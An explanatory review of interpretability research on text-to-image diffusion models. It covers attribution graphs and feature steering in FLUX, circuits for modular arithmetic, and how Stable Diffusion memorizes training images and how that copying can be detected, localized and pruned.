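Searching by activation for features to steer "baseball bat" finds features that are active on those words, which Mazur and colleagues call concept features. The attribution graph for one such feature also contained text features for related words such as "batter", "hand" and "glove", which were not active on "baseball bat". They call these context features.

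They suppressed five features of each kind in 48 pictures. Annotators compared each result with the original without knowing which features had been suppressed. Suppressing the concept features replaced or removed the bat in 45.8% of pictures, for instance by turning it into a ball. Suppressing the context features did so in only 6.3%, but in 87.5% it left a bat-shaped object that no longer looked like a baseball bat, often a plain wooden stick. The 87.5% figure depends heavily on the judge. A vision-language model that labeled the same pictures counted many of the sticks as clear bats, which lowered the figure to 37.5%, but it still found this outcome more often with the context features than with the concept features.

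Negative contributions can point to competition between concepts. In the graph of an image feature for cats, a text feature active on the word "dog" had many negative connections. Mazur and colleagues suspected this text feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs, so they changed it in 36 pictures generated from prompts for dogs. In the table, a strength of −60 means they multiplied the feature's activation by −60.

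| Features changed | Strength | Pictures in which a cat appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | −60 | 0% |
| Dog features | −60 | 2.8% |
| Dog features and suppressor | −20 and −30 | 36.1% |

Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 of the 36 pictures but almost never produced a cat. The combination worked far better, although the team acknowledges that the strengths also differed. Because a negative multiplier reverses the suppressor instead of switching it off, the result shows that the reversed feature can help produce a cat, but not that its normal activity prevents cats from appearing. Setting the suppressor to zero while suppressing the dog features would test that directly.

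Nearly all the interventions in the study use multipliers this large, so changing any feature might have such effects. One experiment included a control for this. It examined a layer-12 feature that was active on reflections and whose main source in the graph was a similar feature in layer 11. Among pictures in which suppression weakened or removed the reflection, the water or mirror surface remained intact in 38 of 44 for the layer-11 feature and 18 of 48 for the layer-12 feature. Suppressing two other layer-11 features, which ranked far lower in the graph, left all 85 test pictures unchanged, so the strength of the suppression alone does not explain the effect on reflections.

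Other cases were less successful. Amplifying "right" features and suppressing "left" ones at a strength of 10 moved a red object to the right in 85% of pictures, but at a strength of 30 most pictures became unrecognizable. The team found no clear position features among the image tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues found gradients across the image in their small model. When prompts asked for five objects, amplifying the features for "five" raised the average count from 5.3 to 6.4. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", amplifying features for emptiness removed the cat from 12.5% of pictures, compared with 8.75% when no features were changed. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from every picture.

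### The white stop sign

In the graph of the red image feature for the prompt "a white stop sign", red-related text features active on "stop sign" raised the image feature's input, while features for white lowered it. The red-related features had the stronger effect, so the sign came out red. Suppressing the red image feature alone fixed only a minority of the pictures. Also suppressing three of the red-related text features from the graph produced the right color in 26 to 30 of 30 pictures. Results were similar for a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate.

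Changing four features instead of one could help regardless of which features they are, so Mazur and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the three additional features. They used eight prompts with 30 starting noises each, and one annotator judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced them. All figures are percentages.

| Features suppressed | Requested color | Still red | Object destroyed |
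|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red image feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Plus the three most often active together with it | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Plus three from the attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph's lead over co-activation in producing the right color is not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage is that it destroyed fewer objects, but this also depends on the judge. With the vision-language model as the judge, the gap was only 2.5 percentage points, which was not significant either.

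The averages also hide large differences between prompts. The graph's features destroyed the blue strawberry in all 30 pictures, which accounts for about 30 of the 33 objects they destroyed across all eight prompts. Eight prompts are too few to tell how often a case like the strawberry would occur, and three of them came from the original demonstration.

The advantage was larger on the other two models, where Mazur and colleagues chose new features from new graphs. The vision-language model judged all the pictures in the next table, which covers only cases where it considered the original object red.

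| Model | Requested color: graph | Requested color: co-activation | Destroyed: graph | Destroyed: co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 "schnell" | 79.3% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| FLUX.1 "dev" | 81.9% | 62.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 65.7% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

The difference went in the same direction on three models, which is better evidence for the graphs than the small difference on "schnell". But even the better method destroyed a third of the objects on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The team did not repeat the bat, dog and reflection experiments on these models.

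### What the graphs leave out

A graph explains the input to one feature at one position and step, rather than a whole picture. For image features, other features account for an average of 46% of the input, not counting its constant part. Error vertices account for 30% and the initial embeddings for 12%, and thresholds and pruning remove the rest. For text features, other features account for 84%, so the graphs are less complete for image features, which are closest to the picture.

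Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from the word "red" to an image position, but not why that position attended to "red". Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when a language model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had little influence in the graph, probably because it acted mainly by changing the attention weights. In an image generator, the frozen weights help determine which object gets which color, so these graphs can't fully explain how binding works.

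The graphs also stop at layer 15, so they don't show how the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks turn an active "red" feature into red pixels. Those blocks run normally during the interventions.

The examples came from an exploratory search in which Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, keeping those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They say they did not select graphs by whether the later intervention worked, and they report several failures. The successful cases show that such circuits can be found in FLUX, but they do not show how much of its behavior these circuits explain.

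### Arithmetic with pictures

Nobody knows the correct circuit for drawing a stop sign, so it is hard to tell whether a graph shows it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a task with a known correct algorithm. A one-layer diffusion transformer receives pictures of two letters, with A to W standing for the numbers 0 to 22, and must turn noise into a picture of the letter for their sum. Sums start again from 0 after 22, so D (3) plus V (21) makes 24, which wraps around to 1, or B.

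The team trained the model on 90% of the possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. When each letter had one fixed picture, the model first memorized the training pairs while failing on new ones, then abruptly became almost perfect on both. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking."

One way to add such numbers is to place them around a circle, like hours on a clock with 23 hours, and add their angles. A number $a$ has the angle $\omega_k a$, where $\omega_k = 2\pi k/23$ and $k$ is the number of turns around the circle that all 23 numbers make together. The cosine of the combined angle follows from a standard identity:

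$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$$

A network that computes the sum this way must multiply a wave that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies weights by values, and the softmax makes the weight on each letter depend on both letters.

Kim and colleagues found waves of single letters in both the attention weights and the values, mainly at $k = 1$, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the feedforward layer's nonlinearity, the single waves had largely given way to products. In the direction associated with the correct answer at $k=1$, the activation was close to

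$$138{,}910\cos(\omega_1 a)\cos(\omega_1 b) - 139{,}849\sin(\omega_1 a)\sin(\omega_1 b)$$

The two coefficients are almost equal in size and have opposite signs, as the identity requires. Across the four frequencies, the expected products explained 87% to 96% of the variance. This is a very specific match, but the team did not test whether removing these waves makes the answers fail.

An attribution graph might not have revealed this algorithm. In a review by researchers from several AI organizations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen discuss others' evidence that language models add numbers using trigonometry. Transcoder graphs of the same task instead showed features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can trace how a model adds 57 and 39 without giving a rule for all numbers. Graphs could likewise fail to show how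 FLUX computes anything that varies continuously, such as hue or position. Training transcoders on the arithmetic model would be a good test, because its algorithm is already known.

### When the model stops calculating

Kim and colleagues then used 256 different handwritten pictures of each letter. The one-layer model now failed to generalize until they added a feedforward layer before attention. The added layer grouped different pictures of the same letter, and the model reached 94% accuracy on new pairs. A standard two-layer model also generalized.

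To find out when the calculation happens, they took a picture of a wrong answer, added the noise that belongs to a certain step, and let the model continue from there. The model could still replace the wrong letter with the right one at early steps, but it never did from step 20 of 50 onward. In training, the noisy picture always came from the right answer, so once a letter is visible, the model can reduce its error just by removing the noise from it. This may also explain why suppressing the cat features in FLUX has no effect at late steps.

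The activations changed at about the same time. The waves were concentrated at a few frequencies at first, then spread out. Kim and colleagues measured this spread using entropy and identified the step at which the rise in entropy accelerated most. Across different ranges of numbers and two sets of handwritten characters, this step predicted when the model would stop correcting wrong answers, with an $R^2$ of 0.84.

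That marker may not work for the large generators. The arithmetic models predict the clean image directly, whereas FLUX predicts a velocity and Stable Diffusion 1 predicts noise. In a simpler version of the task with points on a circle, a model trained to predict velocity stopped correcting errors at step 36, but the marker placed the change at step 1. A model trained to predict noise stopped at step 34, and the marker placed the change at step 3. Both models lost the ability to correct errors, as the arithmetic models did, so the shift seems more general than the method for locating it.

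It is also unclear whether these findings hold in larger models. The arithmetic models have between 7 million and 106 million weights, while FLUX has 12 billion. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (2025), which studied circuits in a face generator with 262 million weights, warns that larger models may spread a function over redundant components. Outside arithmetic, a different measure, based on how well the activations separate classes, gave more encouraging results. Kim and colleagues tested it at seven places in a U-Net trained on small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, and at each place it located the loss of error correction to within 6% of the sampling process.

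## Internal signs that an image is memorized

Large image generators memorize some of their training data, as the arithmetic model memorized its training pairs before it could add unseen pairs. For certain captions, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates almost the same close copy of a training image from any starting noise. The network's predictions for these captions already look unusual at the first denoising step, before any picture is visible.

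### What counts as a copy

In verbatim memorization, the output is nearly identical to a training image. In template memorization, the output copies only part of a training image or its composition, while colors or patterns vary. For example, one caption for a curtain produces the same room every time, with a different pattern on the curtain.

In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe how researchers discovered that diffusion models memorize images. Somepalli and colleagues found copies by comparing generated pictures with the training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues extracted training images by generating many pictures per caption and looking for captions whose pictures were nearly identical.

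Also in 2023, Ryan Webster published the 500 captions that most work on Stable Diffusion 1.4 relies on. He distinguished three kinds of cases: matching verbatim cases, where the model copies the caption's own training image; retrieval verbatim cases, where it copies training images that had other captions; and template cases.

The usual measure of copying is SSCD, a score computed with a network trained for copy detection. The network turns each image into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so identical images score 1. Edits such as a color shift change the score only slightly. Many studies count a score above 0.7 as a copy, and others use 0.5.

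The 500 captions in Webster's set vary in how reliably they produce copies. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, point out that Webster assigned a type to only 345 of them, including 86 verbatim matches, and that some captions give copies only from particular starting noises. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, generated 20 pictures for each of the 446 captions whose training image they could obtain. Only 135 captions produced any picture with an SSCD score above 0.7. This test compares each picture with the caption's own training image, so it can miss copies of other images.

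### A large gap between the two predictions

With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise determines much of the picture. Different prompts often give similar layouts and colors if they start from the same noise. With a memorized prompt, the noise hardly matters, so the prompt must be changing the network's predictions a great deal. Wen and colleagues measured this change as the average gap between the predictions with and without the prompt:

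$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\right\|$$

Classifier-free guidance already computes the predictions with and without the prompt, so the measurement adds almost no computation. The team tested it on Webster's 500 captions and 2,000 other prompts. The table includes AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen memorized prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

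| Method | AUC | Memorized prompts found, at 1% false alarms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, one picture, first step | 0.960 | 76.0% | 0.2 |
| Gap, four pictures, first ten steps | 0.998 | 98.2% | 7.5 |
| SSCD similarity among 16 finished pictures | 0.934 | 52.3% | 39.6 |

Template cases tend to have a smaller gap than verbatim ones, as expected if the prompt fixes only part of the picture.

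The gap can also show which words trigger a copy. Wen and colleagues computed how much a small change in each token's vector affects the gap. Changing the two most influential tokens greatly reduced the copying, whereas extensive changes to less influential ones did not stop it. Some of the triggers were symbols or seemingly trivial words.

A large gap identifies a suspicious prompt, but not which image it copies. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, tested this by shuffling captions among memorized images. The gap separated verbatim cases from ordinary training images with an AUC of 0.999, but correct from shuffled caption-image pairs with an AUC of only 0.606. Starting from a noisy version of the image in question raised the second AUC to 0.887.

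### How guidance turns a close fit into a copy

Kim and colleagues explain mathematically why the gap is already large at the first step. They consider a network that predicts the noise added to a training image $x^*$, given its caption. If the squared error, which is the training loss for this pair, is low enough, the clean prediction lands on the training image. The loss has to be extremely low at the first step because an error in the predicted noise becomes much larger in the clean prediction (about 10 times if $\bar\alpha_T = 0.01$). In one dimension, their bound guarantees that the prediction lands within 0.5 of the target at least 90% of the time only if the average loss is below about 0.00025. Generation starts from pure noise, which is almost indistinguishable from a noisy training image when $\bar\alpha_T$ is near zero.

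The unprompted run has no clue to the target, so it predicts roughly the average of all training latents, $\mu$. With a guidance scale of $g$, the guided clean prediction is therefore about

$$\mu + g\,(x^*-\mu)$$

Suppose the latent is a single number, the average is 0, the target is 1 and the guidance scale is 7.5. The prompted run predicts 1 and the unprompted run predicts 0, so the guided prediction is 7.5, which is 7.5 times as far from the average as the target is.

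Only a small share of this prediction enters the next latent. If $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the share is 0.042, so the latent moves by 0.31, compared with 0.04 without guidance. A training image with the same amount of noise would contribute only $\sqrt{0.02}\approx 0.14$. After one step, the latent therefore contains more than twice as much of the target as a noisy copy of the training image would. The unprompted run is also given this latent, so its prediction can start to move toward the target even without the caption.

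At the last step, the output is 7.5 times the prompted prediction minus 6.5 times the unprompted one. If both predictions equal 1, the value for an exact copy, the output is also 1. If the prompted prediction is 1 but the unprompted one is only 0.8, the output is 2.3, so an accurate prompted prediction alone does not guarantee a copy.

It would be natural to conclude that closer agreement between the runs means stronger memorization. To see why that fails, suppose the caption raises the probability of the target from 0.1% to 50% before the network considers the latent. The latent then makes the target more or less likely relative to other images:

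| Factor by which the latent favors the target | Probability with caption | Probability without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9 |
| 30 | 96.8% | 2.9% | 93.9 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The runs agree equally well whether the target is almost ruled out or almost certain, so their agreement indicates a copy only if they predict the training image.

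Measurements in Stable Diffusion 1.4 fit this account. The first clean predictions were closer to the training image for memorized captions than for other captions. The gap between the two runs rose early and then shrank for both groups. It was smaller for the other captions over most of the process, even though their predictions were further from their training images.

The account assumes that predictions stay within a fixed range, that the first latent is almost pure noise, and that each run makes the best possible prediction, which is the average of all clean latents, each weighted by its probability given the noisy one. The analysis of agreement also assumes that the latent provides the same evidence in both runs.

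The account makes the strong assumption that the network's predictions are optimal for its finite training set. Such a network would reproduce the training image for every caption that belongs to only one image, and real generators don't. The account explains how a network copies an image when it fits the image-caption pair closely, but not why it fits some pairs much more closely than others. Duplicated training images are one known cause.

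### Attention on a few tokens

In *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) found a sign of memorization inside the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, image positions give more than 80% of their attention to the start token, which precedes the prompt and so contains no information about it. With memorized prompts, much of this attention goes instead to a few trigger tokens, which can be words, the end token or padding.

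The team used entropy, $-\sum_i \bar a_i \log \bar a_i$, to measure how widely attention is spread, where $\bar a_i$ is the average attention weight on token $i$. Concentration on a trigger token can increase the entropy. For example, if an ordinary prompt gives weights of 0.9 to the start token and 0.05 to each of two words, the entropy is 0.39. If the weights are instead 0.5 on a trigger token, 0.4 on the start token and 0.1 on another word, the entropy is 0.94.

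Memorized prompts have higher entropy at late steps. At the first step, they have lower entropy, because the model then draws on many words in ordinary prompts but relies on the triggers in memorized ones. Kim and No summarize the finding as lower entropy, which is true only at the start.

The triggers also depend on the type of memorization. For matching verbatim captions, more attention goes to the end token and padding. Their vectors summarize the whole caption, so they can identify one training image. Retrieval and template captions often share a sentence pattern, and more attention goes to the shared words.

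*Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the end token to find the copied part of a picture. In memorized pictures, the token's attention map is unusually bright at the last steps, a pattern the paper calls "bright ending", and the bright area tends to cover the copied region. Ren and colleagues' findings suggest a likely explanation. In an ordinary picture, each region relies on the words that describe it, such as "dogs" or "grass", and attention to the end token's summary of the prompt fades. A copied region can keep using the summary because the summary identifies the training image.

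High attention on the end token is not a sign of memorization in every model or for every type of memorization. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) found a strong attention peak at the end token for verbatim memorization in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but other tokens often had higher peaks. For template memorization in Stable Diffusion 2.0, memorized prompts gave the end token less attention than ordinary prompts did at early steps and about the same later.

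### Copies that depend on padding

Attention weights alone don't show which text vectors the model needs to reproduce a training image. To find out, Kim and No changed the vectors that CLIP passes to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used 458 captions, each of which reliably reproduced a single training image from ten starting noises. The table shows the SSCD similarity between the picture generated from the altered vectors and the one generated from the unaltered vectors, not its similarity to the training image.

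| Change to the text vectors | SSCD |
|---|---|
| Keep only the prompt's words (end token and padding set to zero) | 0.04 |
| Set the prompt's words to zero | 0.42 |
| Set the end token to zero | 0.95 |
| Set the padding to zero | 0.07 |
| Replace the words and the end token with the average padding vector | 0.50 |

Much of the copied image still appears when the prompt's words are removed, but removing the padding tokens eliminates the copy. This is surprising because earlier tests on ordinary prompts in Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL found that padding hardly mattered.

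Kim and No trace the effect to Stable Diffusion 1.4 repeating the end token to fill short prompts up to 77 tokens. CLIP's training directly optimizes only the end token's vector to represent a caption. All previously reported memorized captions have fewer than 40 tokens, so each comes with more than 30 near-duplicates of that vector. Removing the end token itself makes little difference because the duplicates remain.

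Changing a trigger word before encoding still matters, because CLIP mixes information from that word into the vectors of the end token and the padding.

A score of 0.42 is below Kim and No's threshold of 0.5, so the picture keeps its structure but not all its detail. Setting the padding to zero blanks out about half or more of the 77 vectors. The network was never trained on such inputs, so some of the damage may have little to do with memorization.

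Kim and No avoided this problem with a gentler test, filling the empty places with exclamation marks instead of end tokens. SSCD fell to 0.14, while the match with the prompt stayed about the same. Setting the end token to zero as well lowered SSCD to 0.08. This is good evidence that copying in this model relies on the repeated end token during generation, but it doesn't show that the repetition caused the network to memorize the images during training.

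Stable Diffusion 2.1 rarely produces exact copies of training images, which Kim and No attribute mainly to the neutral padding used with its text encoder, OpenCLIP. But the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 also removed duplicates from the training data. Padding and deduplication are both likely causes, and the encoder changed too, so comparing the versions can't separate their effects. Template copies still occur in version 2.1, so a model can memorize parts of images without repeated end tokens.

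### Weakening the triggers

Ren and colleagues' mitigation blocks attention to the end token and padding and shifts it to the start token. Since the triggers vary, Zhao and colleagues look for them separately in each prompt and at each step. Their method, GUARD, finds each token's highest attention weight at any image position and flags tokens that exceed the average by a set number of standard deviations. It then scales down the attention scores of the flagged tokens in the down path and the bottleneck, which gives a new noise prediction $\epsilon^+$. With $\epsilon^-$ for the normal prompted prediction and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the unprompted one, the guided prediction becomes

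$$\epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon^+-\epsilon_\varnothing) - r\,(\epsilon^--\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The $s$ term pulls the picture toward the version with weakened triggers, and the $r$ term pushes it away from the version that would become a copy.

Zhao and colleagues kept only captions whose generated images scored above 0.7 on SSCD, a measure of similarity, when compared with the training image, because including less strongly memorized captions would make any mitigation look more effective. The table shows the average SSCD between the generated images and the training image.

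| Method | 1.4, verbatim | 1.4, template | 2.0, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Ren and colleagues | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
| Weakened attention only | 0.109 | 0.530 | 0.193 |
| GUARD | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

Most of the improvement comes from weakening attention, so attention to the flagged tokens contributes to the copying. But a token could be flagged even if it receives only slightly more attention than average, because Zhao and colleagues searched thresholds of only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations with GUARD for verbatim cases.

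GUARD also makes pictures fit the prompt less well. In verbatim cases, CLIP similarity fell from 0.346 to 0.266. Template copying in version 1.4 remained substantial, and an existing method that adjusts the starting noise did slightly better, at 0.479.

Comparisons of mitigations depend heavily on settings and captions. Wen and colleagues' method, which changes the text vectors to shrink the prediction gap, left an SSCD similarity score of 0.51 in Kim and No's tests but only 0.115 in Zhao and colleagues' verbatim tests.

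### Sharp peaks and maps of copied regions

A geometric description of memorization uses the shape of the probability density that the network has learned over latents. The density is broad when a prompt allows many different pictures and has a narrow peak when it allows only one. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the second derivative of the log density is $-1/s^2$, so reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.1 changes it from −1 to −100.

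In *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, Jeon, Kim and No (2024) measured this curvature using the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A large negative eigenvalue means the latent can hardly vary in the corresponding direction. The latent has almost no freedom to vary when the image is an exact copy, and a little when it is a partial copy. The difference was already clear at the first sampling step.

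Eigenvalues show how much freedom the prompt leaves, but not where in the picture. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, estimate the curvature for each number in the latent, which gives a map. The map alone is misleading, because a prompt for a black background also leaves the background pixels little freedom. They therefore subtract the curvature measured in a run without the prompt, which captures what is simple about images in general.

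The test used masks of template copies, built from the areas that stay the same across near-duplicate training images. The table gives each method's overlap (IoU) with these masks for Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the cutoff that worked best for that method on the test images.

| Map | IoU |
|---|---|
| Whole picture marked as copied | 0.560 |
| Bright ending | 0.751 |
| Curvature with the prompt | 0.586 |
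| Same, minus curvature without the prompt | 0.899 |
| Same, minus curvature in the less-trained version 1.1 | 0.921 |

Raw curvature is hardly better than marking everything as memorized, so subtracting a baseline model's curvature is essential. The subtraction works with two different baselines, which supports Kim and Lee's view that any model that fits the individual training images less closely is a good baseline. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, bright ending nearly matched the curvature difference (0.933 against 0.943). About 85% of the memorized prompts for version 2 begin with "Shaw Floors", and Kim and Lee suspect that bright ending works well on these visually simple pictures.

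The same analysis also offers a way to interpret the prediction gap. Averaged over the prompts that could have produced a latent, the squared gap at each position equals the difference in curvature with and without the prompt. Wen and colleagues' score therefore roughly sums this excess curvature across positions. For a single prompt, the approximation is most accurate at late steps, when the prompt can be inferred from the latent. The guidance account better explains why the gap works at the first step.

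Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TACO*, found that the curvature of memorized pictures rises sharply near the end of denoising and stays in the same places from one step to the next. They combine maps from the last two steps and smooth them along boundaries in the latent. In their tests on version 1.4, this gave an IoU of 0.942, compared with 0.907 for Kim and Lee's subtraction of the unprompted run. The final step alone gave 0.936, so combining steps adds little. They also used the maps to focus existing mitigations on the copied regions, which improved the trade-off between reducing copying and keeping picture quality.

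### Copies that survive without their caption

López Amado and colleagues measure how consistently the network reproduces a particular image. They fix a noise level, feed the image to the network, and repeatedly feed its clean prediction back in. The image barely changes at low noise levels but gradually becomes more generic at higher ones. An image's critical scale is the highest noise level at which it stays close to the original.

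For a perfectly trained network, theory predicts that the critical scale grows in proportion to an image's distance from its nearest neighbor, but only slowly with the number of copies in the training data. To test the effect of duplicates, the team trained a small generator on a dataset in which some images appeared up to 800 times. Images repeated at least eight times had median critical scales of 1.04 to 1.43, compared with 0.14 for images that appeared once. In a model trained without the duplicates, the same images scored only 0.12 to 0.27, so the repetition caused the difference, rather than anything unusual about the images.

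In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the team compared each image's critical scale with and without a caption. For some images memorized verbatim, the network lost the image sooner with an unrelated caption than with no caption. Without a caption, it could also fill in a missing quarter of these images more accurately. The network had evidently memorized them partly independently of their captions, so changing the text vectors may prevent a copy without removing what the network has stored.

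## Whether a memorized image has a location in the weights

If a network can reproduce a training image, its weights must contain the information needed to do so. The locality claim is that a small set of neurons or weights holds a given training image, so that removing them removes the image and little else. If so, a developer could delete an image from a finished model without retraining it.

A weaker claim is that the set holds only the link from one prompt to the image. Under either claim, removing the set stops the original caption from producing the copy. But if removal breaks only the link, other inputs may still produce the image.

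### Neurons that respond to a caption

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched for such neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using Webster's 500 captions. Their method, NeMo, covers the cross-attention value layers in the down path and the bottleneck, and treats each entry of the value vector as a neuron. Blocking value layers in the up path or neurons in the convolutions had hardly reduced copying.

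NeMo first records how active each neuron is on ordinary captions. It then runs the memorized caption and switches off every neuron whose activity is more than five standard deviations from normal. If the copying continues, it lowers this cutoff and adds the most active neurons in each layer. Finally, it switches these neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps as candidates only those that restore the copying. To measure copying quickly, it checks how similar the network's first steps are across different starting noises.

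For verbatim copies, a median of four neurons remained. Switching them off lowered the SSCD similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. A single neuron was enough for 28 captions. Template copies had a median of 21 neurons, and about a third involved 50 or more. Even switching off 750 of the identified neurons hardly changed image quality on ordinary captions.

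These results fit the weaker claim better. A value neuron in this model has only 768 weights, one for each number in a token's text vector, while the latent of a finished picture has 16,384 numbers. Two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, account for 17% of the verbatim captions. A neuron shared by several podcast covers can't specify any one of them by itself. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out.

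In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration in attention heads. They compared each head's attention maps with and without the prompt, and picked the three heads out of eight whose maps differed most in each of the first four cross-attention layers. They then removed the component of these heads' output along the direction that separates the prompted run from the unprompted one. Average SSCD fell from 0.51 to 0.16, and CLIP similarity to the prompt fell from 0.30 to 0.26. Ordinary captions were almost unaffected. The chosen heads contain 77% of the neurons that NeMo finds in those layers, about twice the 37.5% expected by chance. They tested only the original captions, so their results are also compatible with either claim.

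### A subspace shared by memorized images

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*, looked at individual weights in the second linear layer of each feedforward block of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used an existing pruning method called Wanda, which scores a weight by its size times the activity of its input:

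$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|H_j\|$$

A weight's score is its absolute value times the norm of $H_j$, which lists the activations of its input $j$ over a group of prompts. A weight of 0.5 whose input has a norm of 4 scores 2, while a weight of −1 whose input has a norm of 1 scores 1. The method took the top 1% of weights in each row of the matrix and set to zero those that scored higher on memorized captions than on an empty prompt.

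Chavhan and colleagues identified a set of weights to remove for each of ten groups of ten memorized captions. The ten sets overlapped heavily, and removing any one of them also reduced copying for captions outside its group. Image quality on ordinary captions stayed close to the original. In another test, they fine-tuned the model on a dataset in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. An extraction attack recovered eight of these images before pruning and none afterward. They conclude that memorized images occupy a compact common subspace.

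The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a very large weight can score highly regardless of the prompt. Comparing the scores with those for an empty prompt doesn't solve this problem, since sets computed from ordinary captions might overlap just as much. And if hundreds of images share the same weights, those weights can't be the location of any particular image.

Pruning can also reduce copying without targeting particular images. *Unconsciously Forget* (2025) reports that removing a small part of a model, without knowing what the model has memorized, largely reduces the risk of generating copyrighted content. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes removing the attention heads that contribute least at low noise levels and then fine-tuning, so that the network has less capacity to memorize. A drop in copying after pruning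 therefore doesn't show that the removed parts held the images.

### Pruned images that come back

All five people who wrote *Finding NeMo* later worked on *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), which argues against locality. *Finding Dori* pruned Stable Diffusion with both methods, then tested whether text embeddings other than the caption's could still produce the memorized images. These embeddings need not correspond to any words. The table shows the percentage of verbatim memorized images that the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts, counting an SSCD score above 0.7 as a reproduction.

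| Model | Pruning | Original caption | Other embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 98 | not reported |
| | NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| | Wanda | 0 | 72 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | None | 100 | not reported |
| | NeMo | 6 | 100 |
| | Wanda | 0 | 53 |

After NeMo, very little searching was needed to recover the images, so NeMo had removed little more than the link from the caption to the image. After Wanda, recovering them took much more searching, and 28% of the images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not return within the search limit. Wanda may therefore have damaged some of the stored information as well. Removing 10% of the weights instead of 1% prevented the images from returning but substantially damaged the model's other pictures.

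A text embedding contains 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the latent, so it could in principle describe a picture that the model never stored. To test this, Kowalczuk and colleagues applied the same search to images that the model had not memorized. Within the same limit, the search reproduced at most 2% of them, although their average SSCD score rose from 0.17 to 0.48.

With about ten times the effort, the team could make the model reproduce every non-memorized photograph they tried. Reproducing an image is therefore not enough to show that the model memorized it. The result depends on the effort limit, which the team chose after seeing the difference in effort between memorized and non-memorized images. But that difference is large. Even pictures the model had generated from ordinary captions took about four times the allowed effort, while memorized images typically needed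 only a fraction of it.

### Triggers, activations and weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues then collected 100 embeddings that reproduced the same memorized image. If the image had a single location, one might expect these embeddings to resemble each other or at least to have similar effects inside the network.

The embeddings that triggered the memorized image were spread even more widely through embedding space than those of 100 ordinary prompts. A developer therefore could not prevent the image by blocking a single embedding or a small region of them.

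At the first denoising step, the activations for the 100 embeddings of one image were also about as far apart, on average, as those for captions of 100 different memorized images. In the value layers, this adds little to the first finding, because value vectors are a linear function of the text embedding, so widely separated embeddings usually give widely separated values. The feedforward layers provide better evidence, and there the activations for the single image were slightly more alike than those for the different images.

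A large distance also doesn't rule out a shared component. The vectors (5, 1) and (−5, 1) are far apart, but both have a 1 in the second position. If that entry triggered the copy, the average distance would not reveal it.

The pruning methods also picked different weights for different embeddings of the same image. The team measured agreement between two sets of weights by intersection over union (IoU), which was below 0.6 in most layers for Wanda. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 elsewhere, but the high values mostly come from layers where NeMo selected nothing, which count as perfect agreement. When the team repeated NeMo with new embeddings after each round of pruning, NeMo kept selecting different neurons.

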